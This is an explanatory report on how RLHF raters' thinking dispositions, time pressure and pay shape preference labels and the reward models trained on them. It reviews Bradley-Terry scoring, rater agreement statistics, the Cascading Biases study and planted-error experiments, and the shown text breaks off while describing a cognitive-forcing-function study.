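# How raters' thinking style and effort shape preference data and reward models

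## How comparisons train a reward model, and how thinking style and effort are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Raters, who are mostly paid workers, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, is trained on many thousands of these choices to score any answer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Raters see very little of what it writes during this last stage, so the training relies on the reward model's scores, which are based only on the raters' earlier choices.

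So it matters how raters make those choices. A rater who enjoys picking arguments apart and has ten minutes may look up a suspicious date, while one with forty seconds and a quota may skim both answers and choose the one that looks more thorough. We need methods from the statistics of paired comparisons and the psychology of how hard people think to test whether such raters do choose differently, and to measure how much of any difference ends up in the reward model.

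### From two answers to one recorded choice

Companies publish little about how they collect preference data today. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and that many teams now use judgments from AI models instead. This report therefore still relies heavily on two descriptions from 2022.

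In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model. The rater types a message, such as a question or a request for help with a document, and sees two answers. The rater picks the more helpful and honest one and marks on a scale how strong the preference is. The conversation continues from the chosen answer, and the rater compares two new answers after each follow-up message. A typical conversation yields about four comparisons. For a separate harmlessness dataset, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful answer.

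The researchers then discarded most of the detail. They dropped every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest available preference, and treated all the others as binary and equal in weight. Each remaining comparison records only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, so a choice that took four minutes and a web search looks the same as one that took five seconds. Lambert describes the same reduction elsewhere. Whether raters see a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice, the reward model usually gets a binary signal.

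For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split every ranking into all its possible pairs. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. This saves a lot of reading, but one careless ranking of nine answers can produce 36 labels that all reflect the same lapse.

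A preferred answer can be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be better than the alternative shown, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

### Fitting the scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips, and compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. For two answers A and B, the formula is:

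P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks answer A, rA and rB are the scores the reward model gives answers A and B, exp is the exponential function, and b represents how reliably choices follow the scores. The scores affect P only through their difference, so adding 10 to both would leave P unchanged. The reward margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

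Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, and b is 1. The margin is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would pick A.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose A's score is 1 point higher than B's. If the rater picks A, the penalty is about 0.31, and training widens the margin slightly. If the rater picks B, the penalty is about 1.31, and training narrows the margin with a push nearly three times as strong. With 73 votes for A and 27 for B, the pushes cancel and the margin stays at 1. With 60 votes for A and 40 for B, it would shrink to about 0.4.

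The margin between two answers' scores therefore represents a predicted share of raters who would prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues tested how accurate these predictions were. For reward models they trained on helpfulness data alone, the margin predicted very well how often raters had preferred the higher-scoring answer. Models also trained on harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. These results measure calibration to raters' choices. The formula has no separate term for whether an answer is true, so truth can affect the scores only through those choices.

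### One reliability for everybody

With the margin fixed at 1, the rater picks A 88% of the time at b = 2, 62% at b = 0.5, and 50% at b = 0. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls b the rationality coefficient and explains that the common form of the model sets it to 1. Choices alone can't determine b, because doubling b and halving every margin leaves all the predictions unchanged. To estimate it, researchers need some outside standard for the right scores.

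In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to using a single fixed b because it assumes that all raters are equally reliable on every item and that their departures from the underlying scores are uniform noise. Some researchers let b vary by rater, but the default model uses the same b for the rater who checked the date and the rater who didn't.

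Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for some human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the choice, so no answer's expected share of the votes can exceed 95%. This is a sensible way to account for accidental mistakes, but it too applies equally to every rater.

### Four things that "careful" can mean

Calling a rater careful can mean that the rater likes thinking, is good at catching a wrong first impression, has a job that allows for care, or took care over a particular item. A rater can be careful in one of these senses but not another, and researchers measure them in quite different ways.

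The standard measure of a person's disposition to enjoy thinking is need for cognition. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced a 34-item questionnaire for it in 1982, after writing 45 statements and keeping those that separated university faculty from assembly-line workers. Those groups differ in more than how much they enjoy thinking, so the scale might measure some of their other differences too. *The efficient assessment of need for cognition* (Cacioppo, Petty and Kao, 1984) cut the questionnaire to the 18 items that most studies use. *The Need for Cognition Scale*, from the Wabash National Study, lists all 18, including "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and the reverse-scored "I only think as hard as I have to." On the original nine-point response scale, totals run from −72 to +72.

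*The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) describes need for cognition as a stable personality trait. It reports that the internal consistency of the Need for Cognition Scale generally falls between 0.80 and 0.90 (1 would be perfect), and offers a six-item version that would fit easily into a rater's sign-up form. But somebody who loves hard problems in general may not want one at the end of a shift, and the usual scale would not measure that. In *Measuring Motivation for Cognitive Effort as State*, participants instead rated "Right now, I prefer complex to simple problems", with instructions to answer for the present moment.

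Actively open-minded thinking is also a disposition, but it concerns evidence rather than effort. It is a willingness to look for reasons against one's own view and to weigh them fairly. The psychologist Jonathan Baron named it in the 1980s, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West built an early scale in 1997. A typical item is "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) presents a 13-item version and reviews 25 years of results. High scorers do better on a wide range of reasoning problems, often even after researchers control for cognitive ability.

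However, the same review reports that high scorers are no better at avoiding myside thinking, the habit of favouring one's own side of a question, even though avoiding it is central to the trait. This may be partly because people are reporting their principles. UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, a page on a short version of the scale, says that the scale assesses beliefs about whether actively open-minded thinking is good. A rater can sincerely believe that people should weigh contrary evidence and still approve, without much scrutiny, an answer that supports the rater's own opinion.

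Cognitive reflection is closer to an ability or a habit, and it is measured by having people solve problems. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the cognitive reflection test (CRT), which consists of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people must work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first.

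Among 3,428 people, most of them American university students, the average score was 1.24 out of 3. A third got nothing right and 17% got everything right. People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong also thought it was easy. They guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while people who got it right guessed 62%. If something similar happens when a language model gives a plausible but wrong answer, a rater's sense that a comparison was easy is poor evidence that the rater got it right.

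Frederick found that people who like thinking tend to do better on the CRT, but the correlation between CRT scores and need for cognition was only 0.22, so either one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The CRT's correlations with the SAT, the ACT and a short intelligence test that employers use were about twice as high, between 0.43 and 0.46. Frederick grants that reading comprehension and mathematical skill surely help on the test. If a study finds that high CRT scorers give better labels, the reason may therefore be their ability or schooling rather than their reflectiveness.

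Time pressure and pay can be recorded without a questionnaire because the researcher or employer sets them, for example as seconds per item or cents per label. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison, which is reasonable for two video clips of a second or two each but far too short for two long medical answers. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, a freelancing site where they could pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where pay is per task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The team did not test both pay schemes with the same people, so the effect of pay can't be separated from differences between the workers on each site.

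Effort is the attention and work a rater puts into one judgment. It is a behaviour, usually measured by traces such as time on the page, scrolling, clicks or keystrokes. Horter and colleagues credit Singhal and colleagues (2024) with using clicks and time spent to adjust b. None of these traces measures effort directly. A rater who spends ninety seconds on a page may be reading carefully or taking a phone call, and an expert may spot in ten seconds something a novice misses in three minutes.

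*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) concerns people who use AI systems rather than rate them. It treats overreliance, which includes accepting a system's wrong output, as a behavior rather than a feeling or attitude. It lists low need for cognition and limited time and mental capacity as separate influences on overreliance. Limited time and capacity can lead people to overrely on a system even when they aren't particularly inclined to trust it.

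### Satisficing, and two kinds of error

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a theory of how much effort people put into survey answers. Answering a question properly, he argued, takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, combining it into a judgment, and reporting the judgment. Some respondents instead *satisfice*, a word Krosnick borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on an option that is good enough. They either go through the steps half-heartedly or skip the middle two and give whatever answer looks acceptable. According to the theory, satisficing is more likely when the task is harder and when respondents have less ability or motivation.

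The theory applies fairly well to preference comparison, although it came from opinion surveys, where respondents usually have no errors to catch. A thorough rater reads the prompt and both answers, checks the claims that matter, weighs the strengths against the faults, and chooses. A satisficing rater does less of this. Need for cognition and pay relate to motivation, the CRT relates roughly to ability, and time limits make the task harder. Any effects of these factors would have to appear in the effort a rater puts into the item.

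The same amount of skipped checking can affect a reward model differently depending on how raters choose instead. Imagine 100 raters comparing a correct answer with a longer one that contains a mistake. Forty of them check and pick the correct answer. If the other 60 pick at random, the correct answer wins by about 70 votes to 30. This random error shrinks the correct answer's lead but doesn't reverse the result. If the 60 all pick the longer answer, the error is systematic. The wrong answer wins by 60 to 40, and a reward model trained on those votes would score it higher.

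Adding more raters of the same kind will reduce random error but not systematic error. Horter and colleagues illustrate systematic error with a puzzle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People are told that Linda is outspoken and was concerned with social justice as a student, and asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Asking another thousand people would give a more precise estimate of how many choose it, but the majority would still be wrong.

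There is some evidence that the simple noise model works better than this suggests. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimated b from behaviour instead of assuming a value, and found that the resulting model could approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the reward it inferred. But as long as b is positive, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the higher-scoring answer will get more than half the votes, so no positive value of b can turn a 60 to 40 majority for the wrong answer into evidence for the right one.

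### How often raters agree

Most comparisons have no known correct answer, so researchers usually judge the quality of preference data by agreement. Reported agreement rates for pairs of answers are mostly between about 60% and 80%.

The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues report for Anthropic's data is at the low end, but it measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, not agreement among crowdworkers. The team called it poor and also suspected that the sample was an unlucky one. They had selected raters by spot-checking their writing rather than the quality of their labels, on the theory that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. When the team drew up its list of preferred workers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, so one person's habits can have a large effect on the dataset.

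OpenAI's raters agreed with each other more often than Anthropic's did. The InstructGPT paper reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data, and 77.3% among a separate group whom the researchers had not screened. In earlier OpenAI work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. OpenAI's tasks and instructions differed from Anthropic's, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's raters were more careful.

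Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two students per pair. The students could also say that neither answer was better. The two students gave the same verdict 59% of the time. Students also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the preference implied by their scores matched their stated preference in only 60% of cases, about as often as two students agreed with each other. Ties explain part of the mismatch between scores and stated preferences, since counting "no preference" as compatible with either choice raises the 60% to 88%.

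People don't always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. When they had initially found one answer only slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 cases, not far from chance. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some apparent disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

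Raw percentages also include agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of about 0.41. Fleiss' kappa, a closely related measure, was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35), as one might expect if some disagreement reflects genuine differences in taste.

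Kappa can be zero even when two raters agree almost every time. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0 because two people who accept nearly every pair would agree that often by chance. These figures don't show whether either person would have noticed a bad pair.

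Agreement alone can't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, even under the generous assumptions that every pair has a right answer, all raters are equally accurate, and their mistakes are independent. Under those assumptions, two raters who are each right 75% of the time will agree in about 63% of cases, either because both are right (56%) or because both are wrong (6%). Two raters who are each right only 25% of the time will agree exactly as often.

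Under the same assumptions, a model can agree with an expert more often than experts agree with each other. The experts in the research-report study agreed 71.4% of the time, which implies that each was right about 83% of the time. A model that was always right would therefore match a single expert in about 83% of cases. That is well above the 71.4% that the study, making a common inference, treats as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the experts' labels.

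Independence is the least safe of these assumptions because raters share shortcuts, which raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Clicking a link would have exposed the fault, but two raters who both skip that check will agree on the answer with the dead link, and their agreement will count as a sign of good data.

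## Cognitive reflection in question writers and the models trained on their work

To trace a worker's thinking style through to a trained model, researchers have to know how the person thinks, which shortcuts they take on the job, and how well a model does after training on their work. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) was an early attempt to measure all three in one group of workers. The task was quite different from preference comparison, since the workers wrote reading-comprehension questions and the models learned to answer questions rather than to score answers.

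The 73 workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For each question, a worker read a Wikipedia passage of 50 to 250 words and wrote a multiple-choice question about it with four options. The team asked for hard questions that nobody could answer from the question alone or the passage alone. Workers earned about $15 an hour. The team admitted only people with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, which probably excluded the site's most careless workers. The workers wrote 1,225 questions while software logged their keystrokes and working time, excluding time away from the screen.

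### Turning shortcuts into numbers

The researchers couldn't observe mental shortcuts directly, so they looked for signs of satisficing, which should lead workers to spend little time or write little. They tried four measures of time, including minutes per question and minutes divided by passage length, and four of writing, including the number of words in the question and the amount of typing. They admit that these measures can mislead, since a worker may think for a long time and then type one short sentence.

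Other traces came from the questions themselves. The team recorded whether the first option was correct, because a worker who has just thought of a question has its answer in mind and may enter it first, before inventing the wrong ones. They also checked whether the correct answer matched words in the passage's first or last sentence, and how much wording a worker reused from one question to the next. To measure copying from the passage, they found the longest sequence of words that the passage and question share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

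A single question with the correct answer listed first is uninformative, because chance would put it there a quarter of the time. The team therefore averaged each measure over all of a worker's questions. They also combined the measures into one, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between workers.

Workers who used one shortcut tended to use others. If the six shortcuts were unrelated, about 82% of workers would be in the top quarter on at least one, and about 4% on four or more. The actual figures were 68% and 14%. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since people who write less usually finish sooner.

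The team then invited the 59 workers who had written at least five questions to take two cognitive reflection tests, and 49 did. One was a seven-item numerical test that included the three original problems with new names and quantities, so that the bat and ball became a carpet and a lamp. The other had nine verbal trick questions. One of them asks what place you are in after passing the runner in fifth place. (Fifth, though many people say fourth.)

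Malaviya and colleagues report significant, medium-sized correlations between the shortcut measures and the test scores, with the highest for the combined measure. These correlations are rough estimates. With 49 people, a correlation of 0.3, the usual benchmark for "medium", has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.54. The team also tried 14 versions of the six measures against three test scores and kept the version of each measure that correlated best. This is a reasonable way to choose measures, but it makes the correlations look somewhat stronger than they would in a new group of workers.

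### Easier questions

If shortcut-prone workers write questions with giveaways, a model should be able to answer them without reading the passage properly. The team tested this with deliberately limited models. Most were versions of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model that is very weak by the standards of 2026. Without the passage, RoBERTa-Large still got 42% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 59% with the passage and options but no question, and 56% with only the first and last sentences of the passage. A simpler model that compared the words in each option with the words in the passage and question got 42%. One of the researchers, allowed 30 seconds to skim each passage, got 80%.

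The handicapped models did best on questions from the most shortcut-prone workers, and their advantage shrank as the team added more typical workers to the group. The pattern largely held on 1,982 questions that another team had collected from a wider range of sources. When the researchers read the questions, they found that those from shortcut-prone workers were more often invalid and more often answerable by matching words. The other workers' questions more often required the reader to combine several sentences.

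Part of this result comes from how the team defined the shortcuts. A worker whose correct answers usually come from the first or last sentence will write questions that a model can solve from those two sentences. Copying is similarly connected to the model that matches words. Time and typing would be a fairer test because they don't describe the question's content, and across workers they correlated only weakly with how solvable the questions were. Putting the correct answer first also avoids this circularity, because the RoBERTa models score each option separately, and it was associated with easier questions.

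All these correlations were much weaker when the researchers pooled the questions instead of averaging by worker. Writing one question quickly is therefore weak evidence about that question's quality, even if writing many quickly is some evidence about the worker.

### Weaker models, or harder tests?

To test the last link, Malaviya and colleagues trained models on questions from the most shortcut-prone third of workers and tested them on the remaining questions. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of questions, either from random groups of workers or drawn at random from the whole pool. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model got right.

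| Measure used to pick the third | Shortcut-prone third | Random groups of workers | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time | 84.27 | 87.42 | 87.14 |
| Little writing | 85.06 | 88.56 | 86.27 |
| First option correct | 87.33 | 87.92 | 88.12 |
| Answer in first or last sentence | 84.78 | 88.07 | 88.43 |
| Repeated wording | 86.86 | 86.64 | 87.50 |
| Copying from the passage | 83.75 | 86.94 | 87.47 |
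| Combined measure | 83.40 | 86.94 | 87.52 |

By the combined measure, training on data from shortcut-prone workers lowered performance by about 3.5 percentage points compared with random groups of workers and 4.1 compared with random questions. Training on random groups of workers lowered performance little or not at all compared with random questions, so the loss seems to depend on which workers supplied the data. Repeated wording made no real difference, and neither did putting the correct answer first, even though that had been associated with easier questions.

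The models were tested on different questions, so the difference in their scores may not mean that shortcuts in the training data made them worse. When the shortcut-prone workers' questions are used for training, the test contains only other workers' questions, which are probably harder. When a random group's questions are used, the test contains questions from both kinds of worker. Suppose every model, however it was trained, gets 92% of the shortcut-prone third's questions right and 84% of the rest. The model trained on shortcut-prone workers' questions would then score 84%, and a model trained on a random group's would score about 86.7%. The difference in test questions alone would produce this gap of 2.7 points, which is most of the gap in the study.

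This explanation works less well for time and writing, which predicted solvability only weakly but still went with gaps of more than 3 points compared with random groups of workers. Compared with random questions, though, the gap for little writing was only 1.2 points. Testing all the models on the same questions would have settled the matter. Each measure also has only one most shortcut-prone third, made up of 20-odd people, so a few unusual workers could have changed the result.

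The researchers grouped workers by their use of shortcuts rather than by their reflection scores, so the comparison doesn't show that a model trained on low scorers does worse. If the correlations are only moderate, reflection scores can easily correlate with shortcut use, and shortcut use with model performance, without reflection scores correlating with model performance.

The team also looked for conditions that bring on shortcuts, and mostly found none. Within each worker's questions, shortcuts were barely more or less common with longer passages (average correlations between −0.09 and 0.13). Shortcuts also didn't build up as workers got through more questions, as would be expected if workers were tiring (correlations between −0.09 and 0.02). But no passage was longer than 250 words, and the team asked workers to stop after 32 questions, or roughly two hours. Someone who compares long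 answers all day may get much more tired.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues offer a rival explanation for repetitive data. Across 14 language benchmarks, they found that the example questions in the instructions often followed set patterns, which workers then reproduced. This could explain habits that all the workers share. It explains less well why workers on the same task differ from each other, unless those who make less effort also rely more on the examples.

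### What a low reflection score measures

Malaviya and colleagues used the reflection tests to check that their measures were related to mental shortcuts. The check depends on why people get the problems wrong. Many psychologists think low scorers are "cognitive misers", people who could work out the answer but don't make the effort.

If wrong answers come from not bothering to think, they should come quickly. In 2017, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues tested this in *Slower is not always better* by timing 391 undergraduates at two British universities on the three original problems, replacing anyone who already knew them. Students who took longer did get more right, but the correlation was only 0.18, so time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. The three problems also had a low internal consistency of 0.47, but correcting for that would raise the correlation with time to only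 about 0.26.

On the bat-and-ball problem, correct answers took longer than the tempting wrong one, as the miser theory predicts. On a problem about how long machines take to make widgets, response times did not differ reliably. The third problem asks when a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day covered half the pond. Students who answered this one faster tended to score higher on the whole test. The pond was half covered one day before it was full, and a student who starts calculating instead of noticing this can lose a lot of time.

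Students who gave the tempting wrong answers typically spent 19 to 25 seconds on them, too long for a snap judgment. On the lily-pad problem, the slowest group was the students who gave other wrong answers. Stupple and colleagues call such people "cognitive wastrels", who put in plenty of effort but lack the mathematics to solve the problem. The distinction matters when hiring workers, because training might help wastrels but not misers.

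Time is as imperfect a measure of effort here as it is with raters, so miserliness may still be one cause of low scores despite the weak correlation, and Stupple and colleagues accept that it plays a part. But the result is evidence against treating a low score as proof of low effort.

Scores on the cognitive reflection test may instead reflect skill with numbers. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (Thomson and Oppenheimer, 2016) found that, among 143 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, scores on the original test correlated at 0.58 with numeracy but only 0.20 with need for cognition. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) tried to separate reflection from numerical skill by counting how often people avoided the tempting answer and how often they then calculated correctly. Numerical ability predicted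 several common decision errors, but avoiding the tempting answer did not independently predict any of them.

In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) report that the Cognitive Reflection Test predicts a wide range of beliefs, preferences and judgments better than ordinary mathematics tests do. They attribute all of this advantage to reflection, and show that questions without any mathematics can measure reflection. Frederick, who devised the test, co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent defence, but it does answer the strongest version of the numeracy objection.

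The verbal questions in *Cascading Biases* help for the same reason, but they don't rule out differences in language skill. A worker with weaker English might write short questions, copy phrases from the passage and fall for verbal tricks even while trying hard.

Familiarity with the test problems can also distort scores. When Thomson and Oppenheimer surveyed Mechanical Turk workers, 63% of an ordinary sample had already seen at least one of the three original problems, as had 94% of those with the site's "Masters" qualification. In another sample, workers who had seen a problem before averaged 1.90 out of 3, compared with 1.29 for the rest. *Cascading Biases* changed the names and quantities in the problems, which was a sensible precaution because earlier research had found that more experienced workers scored higher on the familiar problems but not on new ones of the same kind.

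New test problems become familiar over time. Thomson and Oppenheimer wrote a four-item replacement, and in 2016 at most 29% of the workers in either of their samples had seen any of it. When Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave it to 473 adults in Britain and the United States for *Imperfectly Imperfect*, 41% to 75% had already seen each item. Scores on it correlated at only 0.36 with scores on a less familiar four-item test. Some of that mismatch is due to the noisiness of very short tests, but companies that screened raters with different tests would still hire rather different people. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, proposes having people write out decisions about realistic dilemmas instead, which takes about 12 minutes.

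### Evidence since 2022

As of late 2026, there appears to be no direct replication of *Cascading Biases* with either question writers or preference raters. Newer studies of related labelling jobs are mixed on whether fast or less knowledgeable workers produce worse data.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 165 crowd workers each classify 20 political texts. The researchers expected more knowledgeable and more attentive workers to agree more often with the researchers' own labels. But none of political knowledge, education or total time predicted agreement once they accounted for which task each worker had done. They had lost the timings for individual texts, so this is a fairly crude test of attention. Clearer instructions, tried on one task, noticeably reduced disagreement among the workers.

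*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) includes the time three people took to label the sentiment of each tweet. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9 as the work went on, but they spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disputed. Three people is a very small sample, and they could have agreed on wrong labels.

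*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, comes closer to rating model answers because its 2,784 participants checked an AI system's work. They reviewed suggested carbon-emission figures from company reports, some of them wrong. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the extra work must have caused the difference, regardless of participants' thinking styles. A preference task that asks raters to explain every fault they find but lets them approve an answer with one click would give them the same reason to overlook mistakes.

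## Need for cognition and the detection of planted errors in AI-written text

Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment let more wrong figures through when corrections took extra work. People who enjoy thinking might mind that work less and so catch more mistakes. The easiest way to test this is to plant the mistakes, so that researchers know where they are. Several experiments have planted errors and measured participants' need for cognition, but none used preference comparisons. Participants instead reviewed drafts, took or ignored an AI system's advice, or rated single answers for accuracy.

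Need for cognition could matter in two ways. High scorers might simply catch more errors, which would be a direct effect. Or they might gain more than other people from some kind of help, such as a prompt that makes them stop and think. A standard regression model keeps the two apart:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bN + cP + dNP

Here p is the probability of a correct judgment, N is a person's need for cognition measured from the average, and P is 1 for people who get the prompt and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b is the direct effect of N, c is the prompt's benefit to a person with average need for cognition, and d is how much that benefit changes with each extra point of N.

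If b is large, a company that hires raters can get better labels by choosing different people. If only d is large, this will achieve little unless the company also uses the prompt.

### Reviewing plans and drafts

In an experiment on AI-assisted writing in July and August 2025, 214 people in Britain and the United States each spent about an hour reviewing work by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They first filled in Coelho and colleagues' six-item need for cognition scale and Stanovich and Toplak's 13-item scale of actively open-minded thinking.

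The five tasks were a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of council minutes to tidy up and a news summary. For each, participants saw the source material, the AI's step-by-step plan and the draft based on it. The plans for the notice and the essay were sound. The product-review plan contained a wrong step, the plan for the minutes left out an essential step, and the news plan included irrelevant steps. Each fault carried over into the draft. Finding a fault could take a fair amount of reading, since the product reviews were 971 words long and the draft analysis was 521.

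Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a prompt that depended on their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group worked out what the AI had assumed at a step of its plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and the fourth only clicked a button to proceed. The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted fault or, for a sound plan, raised no false alarm.

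The appendix gives an odds ratio of 1.21 for need for cognition, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.48 (p = 0.07). A rater with a 50% chance of giving accurate feedback would have about a 55% chance if they scored one unit higher on the scale (one point, or one standard deviation if the researchers rescaled the scores). This advantage is small, and the interval just includes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no advantage.

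The odds ratio for actively open-minded thinking was 0.72, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.86. By this estimate, a one-unit increase in the trait would lower a person's chance of detecting an error from 50% to 42%. This is surprising because the trait consists of looking for evidence against one's own view.

There are possible psychological explanations, though the numbers suggest a more mundane one. The scale measures the principles people report, which they may not apply when reading dull council minutes. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2025 paper, instead presents a new questionnaire about what people do with AI answers, with items such as "I consider multiple possible explanations before accepting AI-generated conclusions." The accuracy measure could also work against open-minded people, because two of the five plans were sound and readers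 lost as much credit for doubting one of these as for missing a real fault.

### A ranking turned upside down

The researchers compared the four groups first by raw accuracy and then with a regression model that adjusts for the task, the questionnaire scores and the fact that each person gave five judgments. The order of the groups in the second comparison was the exact reverse of their order in the first.

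| Prompt | Rank by raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI's assumptions | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both exercises | 2 | 42% |
| No prompt | 3 | 52% |
| Imagine a step changing or failing | 4 (worst) | 58% |

Adjustment can change a ranking when the groups contain very different people. These groups were fairly similar, although the differences in need for cognition were borderline (p = 0.05). The ranking of the tasks also reversed. Raw accuracy was lower on the three faulty plans than on the two sound ones, but in the model it was higher on the faulty plans. Differences between people can't explain this reversal, because every participant did all five tasks. The paper nevertheless describes the adjusted results as consistent with the raw ones, and at one point it treats the low figure for the assumptions group as a sign of fewer mistakes.

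The simplest explanation is that the model was predicting *inaccurate* feedback, perhaps because somebody swapped the codes for right and wrong. This is an inference from the published numbers, and it doesn't explain why the adjusted gap between the best and worst groups is 25 percentage points when the raw test implies roughly 12. If the codes were swapped, both trait results would reverse. Open-minded people would be more accurate, with an odds ratio of about 1.39, and people high in need for cognition would be slightly less accurate, at about 0.83.

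Until somebody reanalyses the data, the experiment is poor evidence that either trait helps or hurts. In particular, the odds ratio of 0.72 is not a good reason to avoid open-minded raters.

Some of the findings would hold even with a swap. The association with need for cognition is weak in either direction. Allowing the effect of the prompts to vary with the questionnaire scores didn't significantly improve the model (p = 0.27), so there was no clear sign that the effect depended on those scores, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of 45 to 60 people. In the raw data, participants were more accurate with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt, but neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt.

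A separate model estimated how likely people were to change their readiness rating after the prompt. In this model, as in the raw data, the assumptions group was the most likely to change and the no-prompt group the least likely, so this model probably has no coding problem. More open-minded people were less likely to change their rating (odds ratio 0.60), perhaps because they were stubborn or because they had thought harder before giving the first rating.

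The researchers also watched 12 other people think aloud while working through some of the tasks. One of them skimmed the product-review analysis and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a particular step, where they saw that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the source. Even raters who are willing to think need a place to start, and a good prompt can give them one.

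### Making people decide before they trust

Prompts of this kind are called cognitive forcing functions, a term from research on medical decisions, where a checklist or an enforced pause can interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried them on 199 Mechanical Turk workers taking advice from a simulated AI system. For each photograph of a meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

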